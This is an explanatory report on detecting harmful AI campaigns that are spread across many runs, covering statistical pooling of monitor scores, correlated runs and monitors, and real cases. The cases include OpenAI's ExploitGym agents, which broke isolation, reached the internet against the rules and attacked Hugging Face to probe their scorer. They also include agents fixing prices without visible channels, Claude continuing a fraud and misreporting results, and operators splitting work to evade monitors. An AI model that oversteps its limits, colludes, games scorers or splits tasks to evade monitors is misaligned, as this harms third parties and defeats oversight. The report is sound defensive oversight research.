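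The shifts of 1.2 and 1.7 are therefore too low for detection in a million runs. With 501 harmful runs and a shift of 1.2, the expected excess at the best threshold is about 0.6 standard deviations, well below the practical alarm level of 4. The excess reaches 4 at a shift of about 2.3. The largest-score rule needs a shift of about 2.6 for an even chance of detection at the same 1% false-alarm rate. Higher criticism can still detect a smaller shift than the largest-score rule, but the gap is narrower than the boundary predicts.

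A detection boundary can exist even when scores are not normally distributed or harmful signals differ in strength. In *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, Cai and Wu (2018) derive the boundary for a much wider class of distributions and prove that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions. Under their result, when signal strength varies between harmful observations, the boundary depends on the strongest signals rather than the average. An attacker who keeps most runs inconspicuous but is careless in a few may therefore gain little. Extra variability in harmful scores also helps the overseer. If the variance of those scores were 1.5 instead of 1, the boundary for 501 harmful runs in a million would fall from a shift of 1.2 to about 0.8.

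Below the boundary, no statistical test of the existing scores works, even with more computing power or a better formula for combining them. The overseer needs new information, such as links between runs or scores from a monitor that better separates harmful runs from harmless ones. Without it, the overseer must rely on other safeguards, such as limits on what each run can access or a requirement that a person approve irreversible actions.

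### Errors in the baseline

All of these methods compare the scores with what harmless runs would produce, so they depend on an accurate baseline. Higher criticism is especially sensitive to baseline errors in large collections. Suppose the overseer believes that 1% of harmless runs exceed some threshold, but the true figure is 1.1% because customers have started using the model for a new kind of work. In a million runs, about 1,000 more than expected will exceed the threshold. The standard deviation of the count is about 100, so the higher criticism score is about 10, well above the alarm level, even though there is no campaign.

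In their 2015 review, Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to 3,571 genes from leukaemia patients and got a score of 6.1. They first simulated independent, normal scores and found that the chance of such a result was about 1 in 20,000. When they shuffled the patient data to remove any real signal, the chance was about 1 in 100. The result was still notable, but the idealised simulations had made it look about 200 times less likely to arise by chance than the shuffled data did.

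The same review describes how Neill and Lingwall avoided assuming a bell curve in disease surveillance by comparing each district's count with its own past counts. A count higher than all of the previous 99 would get a p-value of 1/100. An overseer could likewise rank each run against past runs of a similar kind. Small p-values require a long history, though, since 99 past runs can never give one below 1%. This limit matters most for small campaigns. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) finds that leaving out the mildest thresholds reduces the test's power only slightly, but leaving out the most extreme ones can make it useless against very rare signals.

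### Accumulating evidence over time

The 25-run example assumed that the overseer knew when the campaign began and ended. But an overseer usually sees a sequence of runs from one account, and a campaign may start at any point in it. Adding up every score since the account opened would work badly, because years of harmless variation could hide a recent change. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution in 1954. According to *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure* (2013), problems in industrial quality control motivated the method, which was meant to detect a change quickly.

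Page's cumulative sum starts at zero and changes with each new score x:

new total = max(0, old total + x − k)

The overseer subtracts a constant allowance, k, from each score before adding it to the total. Harmless scores average zero, so the allowance pulls the total down, and the rule resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. If the average score rises above k, the total starts to climb, and the overseer raises an alarm when it exceeds a level h. The best allowance for detecting a given shift in the average score is half the shift, so k should be 0.25 for a shift of 0.5.

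The reset keeps the total from going below zero, so an attacker can't use a year of harmless work to offset the high scores of a later campaign. A plain running sum would allow this, because a long series of low scores could push the total far below zero before the campaign began.

Bourazas (2026) works through an example with 20 values in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture. The last ten values have a shift of about 0.45. Each value is added to a running total, less an allowance of 0.25, and the alarm level is 5.6. During the harmless period, which covers the first ten values, the total rises to 1.29, falls back to zero and then reaches 1.57. The next three values are 2.09, 0.99 and 2.90, which take the total to about 3.4, then 4.1 and then 6.8, triggering the alarm. None of the 20 values exceeds 3, so a single-score threshold at 3 would have missed the change. The quick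 alarm was lucky, since the average delay for a shift of this size is about 22 values.

Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but delays detection. The table uses alarm levels for k = 0.25 from Bourazas's lecture, and delays from an approximation in the same lecture.

| Average number of harmless runs before a false alarm | Alarm level h | Average number of runs to detect a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
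| 50 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 200 | 5.6 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 8.6 | 31 |

The detection delay grows more slowly than the average interval between false alarms. Lengthening that interval from 1,000 runs to 10,000 increases the delay only from 31 runs to about 49. A single-score threshold with one false alarm in 1,000 runs would take about 208 runs on average to detect the same shift. Bourazas cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that, for a shift of known size, no other rule with the same average interval between false alarms has a shorter delay.

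A delay of 31 runs is still too long if a campaign does its damage in the 20th run. One false alarm per 1,000 harmless runs can also be a heavy burden. If 10,000 accounts each produce 100 harmless runs a month, the overseer gets about 1,000 false alarms monthly.

A threshold on single scores detects strong signals faster than a cumulative sum does. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares a cumulative sum with a threshold at three standard deviations, both used to detect changes in either direction. For a shift of 0.5, the cumulative sum takes 38 observations on average and the threshold takes 155. For a shift of 3, the cumulative sum takes 2.6 and the threshold takes 2.0. The cumulative sum also has fewer false alarms. According to the chapter, operators often run both at once, which would also suit an overseer who can't predict whether an attacker will divide the work.

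The chapter also describes a "headstart", in which the total begins at half the alarm level instead of zero. Factories use it after repairing a machine, in case the repair failed. It cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of 1 from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the average interval between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430. An overseer could use it for an account that has just returned from suspension.

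The overseer also doesn't have to update the calculation after every run. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes the related problem of deciding which of two known distributions produced all the data. Lorden proved in 1983 that, as the permitted error rates become very small, three rounds of data collection are enough to match the efficiency of checking after every observation. This suggests that reviewing an account's runs in a few batches might be almost as efficient as checking after each one, though the proof doesn't cover a campaign that starts partway through the account's history.

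Cumulative sums still depend on linking, because the overseer has to know which runs form a sequence. If an attacker alternates harmful runs with harmless ones in the same account, the average shift falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the same as the allowance, and the total no longer climbs steadily. At the alarm level of 8.6, the average delay rises from 31 runs to more than 90, about half of them harmful. A smaller allowance would reduce this delay, but would need a higher alarm level to keep false alarms equally rare.

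### Many accounts at once

If a campaign uses many accounts, an overseer can accumulate evidence within each account and then pool the results, even without knowing which accounts belong together. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (Chan, 2015) studies this approach for large numbers of data streams, which here would be accounts. The method gives each stream a score for recent evidence of a change, transforms the scores so that streams with little evidence contribute almost nothing, and adds the transformed scores. The transformation draws on the same theory as the detection boundary.

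Chan simulated 10,000 streams in which some began to show a shift of 1 at the same time. All the rules averaged about 5,000 time steps between false alarms. When 100 streams changed, a rule that used only the largest score took an average of 13.9 steps to detect the change, and two versions of the new rule took 3.9 and 4.5. Adding up the streams' cumulative sums took 12.0, because the many unchanged streams contributed too much random variation. When only one stream changed, the largest-score rule was fastest, at 32.7 steps. The new rules took 37.7 and 49.3, and adding up the cumulative sums took 246.5.

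These results suggest that an overseer who can link runs only within accounts can still recover much of the evidence from a campaign spread across many accounts, as long as each account contributes several runs. If the attacker uses each account only once, linking within accounts gives no advantage over not linking runs at all.

Chan's streams are independent of one another, as are the scores in every example above. Dependence between scores can make false alarms much more frequent. In one example from Bourazas, a moderate positive correlation between successive values reduces the average interval between false alarms from 200 observations to 38.

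## Do runs of the same model behave independently?

Most of the calculations so far assume that one run's score doesn't help predict another's. That assumption is doubtful for runs of the same model, which share weights and often share instructions, and sometimes a workspace.

### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents worked side by side. In one, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time. Eighteen created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half chose to build a ray tracer, which produces images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects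 ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

Anthropic also had between three and eight agents compete as sellers with identical wholesale prices, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings, so an overseer searching for messages between them would have found nothing.

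Results were more mixed in a search for security flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to examine 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws over 27 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Independent agents, each assigned a section of the code, found 21 over 6.5 million tokens. Anthropic had confined the independent agents to core directories, and about half of the group's flaws lay outside them, which accounts for much of the difference. Inside those directories, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token.

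The coordinating group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. Its members had chosen where to search, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Agents with the same weights can therefore do quite different work if their assignments differ.

Anthropic expects agents outside its experiments to vary more, because they will have different contexts and will not all be Claude models. It also expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would, although it reports no human comparison for the branch names or the projects. The runs of a campaign probably fall between these cases, because they share an aim and perhaps some instructions, but each does a different part of the work.

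### Shared inputs make runs agree

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) measured how often separate runs agree when given the same prompt. The runs played a game in which two players each pick one of two actions. The first player does better if the choices match, and the second if they differ. In theory, the first player should choose at random with equal chances, so two runs in that role should agree half the time. Foster tested six models, which reasoned before answering, with three sets of prizes. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and prizes, two runs in the first player's role agreed at least 90% of the time.

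Agreement fell to about 50% for three of the models when they could request a random number. Another model, Gemma 4, seldom requested one when the first player's prize was high, and its runs still agreed at least 93% of the time in those games.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, traced some of this agreement to one line of the prompt. Four agents decided separately whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best when about a third took part. Each prompt contained an identifier, a long string of random digits. When each agent had a different identifier, groups of GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash agents did about as well as if they had chosen independently. When all four agents had the same identifier, they all made the same choice in 91% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups,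 compared with about 20% expected from independent choices.

The agents behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part when it was low enough. Sharing an identifier left the average participation rate about the same, so tests of single agents that measured only this rate would have missed the problem. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced unanimity only to 61% and 69%. Even when the agents had different identifiers, more than 90% took part, instead of a third, if the identifiers began with the same timestamp.

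Runs in the same campaign may share much more than an identifier, such as a plan, a code repository or a set of tools. These experiments give good reason to doubt that runs behave independently. But they measured simple choices, not how suspicious a run looks to a monitor, so they don't show how strongly monitor scores are correlated.

### What correlation does to the error rates

In the earlier example where one flag was enough, a monitor that flagged each of ten independent runs 10% of the time detected 65% of campaigns. Now suppose the monitor can recognise the model's approach in only half of campaigns, where it flags each run 20% of the time, and it flags nothing in the other half. The average per-run rate is still 10%, but the monitor now detects only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 45%, of campaigns. If the runs were so alike that the monitor always flagged all ten or none, it would detect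 only 10% of campaigns at the same per-run rate.

Under this rule, correlation also reduces the share of harmless groups with a false flag, because the flags bunch together in fewer groups. Adding up scores has the opposite problem. If every pair of runs has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum of m scores, each with variance 1, is:

m × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In the earlier example of 25 linked runs, summing independent scores detected 57% of campaigns while falsely flagging 1% of harmless groups. If the scores within a group instead have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of their sum is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8 times as large as with independent scores. Such a correlation could arise if a fifth of the variation in scores came from something that all runs in a group share, such as the customer's line of work. For example, a security company's harmless runs may all look somewhat suspicious, and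 summing their scores counts the same misleading signal 25 times.

The effective number of runs is 25/5.8, or about 4, so the average of the 25 correlated scores is only as precise as the average of four independent ones. An overseer who ignores the correlation will keep the threshold at 2.33, although the standard deviation of the standardised sum is √5.8, or 2.41, instead of 1. The threshold is then less than one standard deviation above the harmless average, and about 17% of harmless groups exceed it.

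Restoring the 1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of 5.6. The table shows the resulting loss of detection for groups of 25, assuming that harmful runs are as correlated as harmless ones.

| Correlation between runs | Effective number of runs | Harmless groups flagged at the old threshold | Campaigns detected after correcting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1% | 57% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 2% | 47% |
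| 0.05 | 11 | 6% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 17% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 24% | 6% |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be easy to overlook, cuts detection by more than half. Longer campaigns don't solve the problem. Although 53 runs were enough for 90% detection when scores were independent, a correlation of 0.2 limits the effective number of runs to at most 1/0.2 = 5, so detection stays below 12% however many runs the overseer adds up.

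The overseer can do better by finding out what the runs have in common. Comparing the security company's runs with harmless runs from other security companies should remove much of the shared variation. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found a similar effect in a study of whether language models make the same mistakes. Models often seemed correlated only because they all failed on hard questions. After adjusting for each question's difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

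But the adjustment can also hide real dependence. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them seemed to vanish, because the method treated their shared mistakes as evidence that the questions were hard. The correlation reappeared when they added more varied models. An overseer could make the same error if it compared a campaign's runs mainly with each other. The comparison runs need to involve similar work but come from unrelated customers.

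### A measure of evidence that allows for any dependence

An overseer who doesn't know the correlation can use e-values, which measure evidence. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, describe an e-value as the result of a bet. The overseer stakes one unit against the hypothesis that a run is harmless, and the e-value is the payout. The payout can't be negative, and if the run is harmless, its expected value is at most 1, so the overseer can't expect to profit. A large payout is therefore evidence of harm. A harmless run's e-value has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, because a higher chance would push the expected payout above 1.

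The average of several e-values is also an e-value, whether or not the runs are related, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. If the overseer flags a group when its average reaches 100, the false-alarm rate per group is at most 1% under any dependence. Vovk and Wang also prove that no rule that treats all the e-values alike and keeps this guarantee can give a result above 1 that is higher than the average.

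Averaging can greatly reduce detection. For the 25-run group, one possible bet pays 2,500 if a run's score exceeds 3.35, which happens for one harmless run in 2,500, and nothing otherwise. The average reaches 100 if any one of the 25 bets pays out. This is the single-score rule from the earlier example, which detected only about 5% of campaigns. Smoother bets can do even worse. The likelihood ratio, the natural bet for a single run, pays only about 4 for a score of 3, so the average would almost never reach 100.

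Like the single-score rule, averaging works better when one run contains most of the evidence, as it would in a campaign with one step that the attacker can't disguise.

Multiplying e-values accumulates weak evidence much faster than averaging them. With 25 independent scores, the product of the likelihood ratios reaches 100 in about 28% of campaigns. Multiplication isn't valid under every kind of dependence, but Vovk and Wang show that it is valid without full independence if each new bet is fair given the results of all the earlier ones. For example, an overseer could use an account's past scores to set the odds for its next run. Another suspicious run from the security company would then add little evidence, because its earlier runs had made such a score likely. This method recovers more evidence than averaging, but a poor forecast of harmless behaviour would undermine the guarantee.

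### One failure can spread, but similarity can also help an overseer

Correlation also affects whether failures are spread out over time or happen together. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful on a given day. If they fail independently, the developer will see about one failure a day and can investigate it. If they fail only when a common input triggers all of them, there will be no failures on most days and 1,000 at once about every three years. The average is the same, but a developer who tested the agents for 100 days would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

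In a piece partly about the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, Anderson argues that harmful behaviour triggered by context can spread in two ways. Agents can pass ideas to one another, or many agents can encounter the same trigger in a shared environment, such as a developer's main code repository. Neither route requires the agents to share a harmful aim beforehand. Evidence that a model has no harmful aim that persists across situations would therefore not rule out a sudden failure of many runs. The size of the risk is uncertain, and Anderson notes that one study found the spread of misaligned behaviour between agents easy to mitigate at present.

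Ordinary decisions can also cause trouble when many agents make them at once. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managing jobs for a system with limited capacity flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

The same habits can help an overseer link runs. Suppose 60% of a campaign's runs share an unusual feature, about the same proportion as in the branch-name experiment. In the earlier collection of 2,500 runs, 15 of the 25 harmful runs would have the feature. If one harmless run in 1,000 also had it, grouping the runs with the feature would bring in only two or three harmless ones. Adding up the group's scores would detect about 30% of such campaigns if the scores were independent, compared with 2% when the overseer had no links. If 5% of harmless runs had the feature, the group would include about 124 of them, and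 detection would fall to about 5%.

Harmless runs of the same model also have the same habits, so a branch called "mvp-game-loop" would link many unrelated customers who had asked Claude for a game. Even different models can produce similar text. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each open-ended request from each of 25 models. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. If the models' answers had been completely separate, all 50 would have come from one model.

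Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request naturally resemble each other. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still had a similarity score above the earlier study's threshold of 0.8. But they also found strong repetition of ideas. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river.

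General similarity is therefore weak evidence that two runs belong to one campaign, because they may only have had similar tasks. Features that are rare among harmless runs on the same task, such as an odd file name that appears under several accounts, are much more useful.

### Monitors from a different model family

The monitor is often a language model too, so it may share weaknesses with the model it monitors, especially if the two are closely related. Anderson recommends always using a different model as the monitor, which is already common, and preferably one from a different family, which is less common. A family is a line of related models, usually from one developer.

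Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this advice in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, which covers 37 models and nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and factual questions. They had one model propose answers and another accept or reject them, then measured how much more often the accepted answers were correct than all the proposed answers. For the newer reasoning models, this gain was largest when the two models came from different families, smaller within a family and minimal when a model checked itself. Models that solved more problems themselves were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

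Other studies suggest the same. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rate an action as safer when the conversation presents it as their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that model judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

A second monitor from another model family may add less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. They tested 15 models on five datasets, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs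 from different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family), and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

The reason is that joint errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two monitors miss harmful runs with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss a run is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

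Suppose the software company, whose monitor misses 63% of harmful runs, adds a second monitor with the same miss rate. If their errors were independent, both would miss 40% of the runs. They would both miss 48% if the second monitor came from the same family (a correlation of 0.36), and 46% if it came from a different one (0.26), so changing families would help by about two percentage points. A second monitor from the same family that missed only 50% of harmful runs would bring the joint miss rate down to 40%, even with a correlation of 0.36. If a flag from either monitor counts, the company also has to allow for the second monitor's false alarms.

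Larger panels of models also make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different families, so using models from different families reduced the correlation only slightly.

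The average correlation can also understate how often all models fail together. Three monitors might each miss half of all harmful runs, with no correlation between any two of them. If they were fully independent, all three would miss the same run one time in eight. But with the same pairwise correlations, they could all miss a quarter of the runs, or none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. The observed 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

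Shared errors may also become more common as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased. However, Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were more useful for checking answers from other model families.

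These results are compatible because they concern different choices. Lu and colleagues had models check another model's work, where a checker may favour reasoning like its own. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge fixed claims that neither had written. A developer with one monitor has good reason to choose it from a different family than the agents. When adding a second, the developer should weigh accuracy more heavily than family, and should measure how often both monitors miss the same harmful runs. None of these studies measured that rate for monitors reading the runs of a campaign.

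## What do real cases show about harm visible only across many runs?

Anthropic and OpenAI have described three campaigns in enough detail to compare what a single run contained with what the whole set of runs showed. In two of them, people spread the work over many runs of Anthropic's model Claude. In the third, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began working together.

The companies give no detection rates or false-alarm rates for these cases. They describe only campaigns that somebody noticed, so the cases can't show how many go unnoticed. Monitors did not necessarily find all the known campaigns. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse, leads come from partners and public sources as well as the company's own detection tools.

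### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities by distillation, training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its answer, which may be a whole run or one step of a longer run.

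| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

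Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

Anthropic gives an example prompt, similar to many of the requests it saw, that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support every insight with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, so a single exchange revealed little. The prompt stood out because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

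In the earlier examples of pooling, each harmful run looked slightly more suspicious than a harmless one. If the requests in a campaign look exactly like ordinary requests, there is no such difference to add up, so the overseer has to compare the runs with one another and look for repetition, coordinated timing or shared payment details. Some of the copying left traces in single exchanges. For example, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and Anthropic has built classifiers to detect such requests.

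Repetition alone is weak evidence, as with the shared habits of Claude's runs. Similar requests are stronger evidence when they come from supposedly unrelated accounts that share a payment method. Anthropic does not say how many harmless groups of accounts looked equally suspicious, so outsiders cannot calculate a false-alarm rate per group.

Linking the accounts was also difficult. They averaged only about 700 exchanges each, and one reseller of access to Claude controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once. These accounts mixed copying with requests from unrelated customers. In the earlier pooling example, mixing 25 harmful runs with 225 harmless ones reduced detection from 57% to 6%.

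The copying continued after the disclosure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes further campaigns since February to seven labs based in China. Operators linked to Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, over nine times as many as the first three campaigns combined. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators moved their traffic to another. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a correctly linked group of accounts may contain several campaigns.

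In another case, Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 questions from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi models, and saved at least some of the answers to train its own models. The questions came through 5,380 accounts, or about six a day from each. A monitor that read one of them would have seen a genuine question from someone who had no part in the copying.

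Even a complete set of linked runs may not reveal the harm. The same report describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people, to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and Anthropic says the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but carried on. To recognise the fraud, an overseer needed to know what the studio was telling its customers. The studio also used other developers' models for different jobs, including suggesting replies and editing pictures, so no single developer had a record of the whole operation.

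### Is the copying illegitimate?

Whether the copying campaigns count as harmful depends on which kinds of distillation one considers legitimate. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to large, covert campaigns that copy another company's model without permission. It argues that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that copying undermines US export controls on advanced chips by giving foreign labs another way to catch up.

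Anthropic also says the campaigns broke its terms of service and its regional restrictions, since it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic itself.

Anthropic says that the resellers gained access with false identities, stolen payment cards and other customers' access keys, which would be fraud even if distillation itself were acceptable. But a monitor that checks only the exchanges can't detect this, and the same question and answer could come from a permitted research project or a prohibited copying campaign. A detection rate for such campaigns therefore depends partly on a developer's rules about who may use its model and for what.

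### An espionage campaign run by human operators

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a group had used it to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, lists only a "likely China nexus".

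Human operators chose the targets and divided the work into small technical tasks. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and Claude lacked the context that would have revealed the task's purpose.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of its activity. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

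Anthropic says "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but does not specify the signal. At its peak, the group's system made thousands of requests, often several per second, which Anthropic says human hackers could not have matched. The company first published a figure of thousands per second and corrected it the next day. Speed and persistence are properties of a sequence of requests, so a monitor that scored each task separately could easily miss them. A cumulative sum, or even a count of requests per account, might catch them.

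Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so the delay before detection is unknown, but some intrusions had succeeded by the time the company had mapped the operation. Anderson concludes that Anthropic's monitoring failed when the operators divided the work. That is fair for the individual tasks, but Anthropic did detect the campaign. The case would therefore count as mostly misses if scored by run, but as one detection, made after some of the damage, if scored by campaign.

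The investigation took ten days, and Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the records. It banned accounts as it identified them, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Acting at once may warn the operators before an overseer has found all their accounts, but waiting gives them more time to do damage. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyber attacks and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier and to investigate operations spread over many runs.

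Even the full set of records was an unreliable measure of the harm. Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. An overseer who believed these reports would have overestimated what the attackers had achieved. Anthropic could also see only what the attackers did with Claude, so it may have missed work they did with other tools.

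By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. In one of the newer cases, a criminal used an access key stolen from one organisation to attack others for about three weeks. An overseer who linked runs by account would have combined the attacker's runs with the legitimate customer's, and might have blamed the customer for the attacks.

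### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, OpenAI gave each agent a program with a security flaw and asked it to use the flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated what happened with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched found a way to contact one another. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

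No person had told the agents to do this. Many of them had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden data without exploiting the flaws, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

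The main dates, largely from OpenAI's account, are as follows.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents for the first time |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages, and finds cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about activity on the research network; staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
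| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an internal service to fail; staff discover that someone or something has gained administrator access to it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents make contact again and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July | A second security alert leads OpenAI to stop the test |
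| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion and one day after agents had gained administrator access to the internal service. The alarm was correct, and the staff who investigated it found the right test and saw that the agents were exchanging messages. They still advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but one possible reason is that a test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, much as a security company's harmless runs can all look somewhat suspicious.

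On 5 July, staff found evidence of a much more serious breach. They took the service offline, removed the agents' shared credentials and closed the route the agents had used. Rebuilding the service also erased the agents' messages. Other employees had noticed these messages in May and June, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about them or understand their significance. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Different employees had each seen part of the evidence, and apparently nobody combined it in time.

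OpenAI then missed the intrusion itself. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. The alert of 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's systems, and staff did not connect it with Hugging Face until the next day, when they found that their agents had taken credentials that Hugging Face had also identified as stolen. This was a week after the attack ended, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

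### What monitoring could have found

This late discovery provides very little evidence about how well a run-reading monitor works, because no such monitor was in use. The agents' runs therefore had no threshold to exceed or stay below. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work. It also had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but they did not run on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The alerts came from tools that watched the computer systems.

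Even a monitor that read each run alone would have had plenty of evidence, because agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." OpenAI later tested some of the runs with its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI reports that in these preliminary experiments the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it checked.

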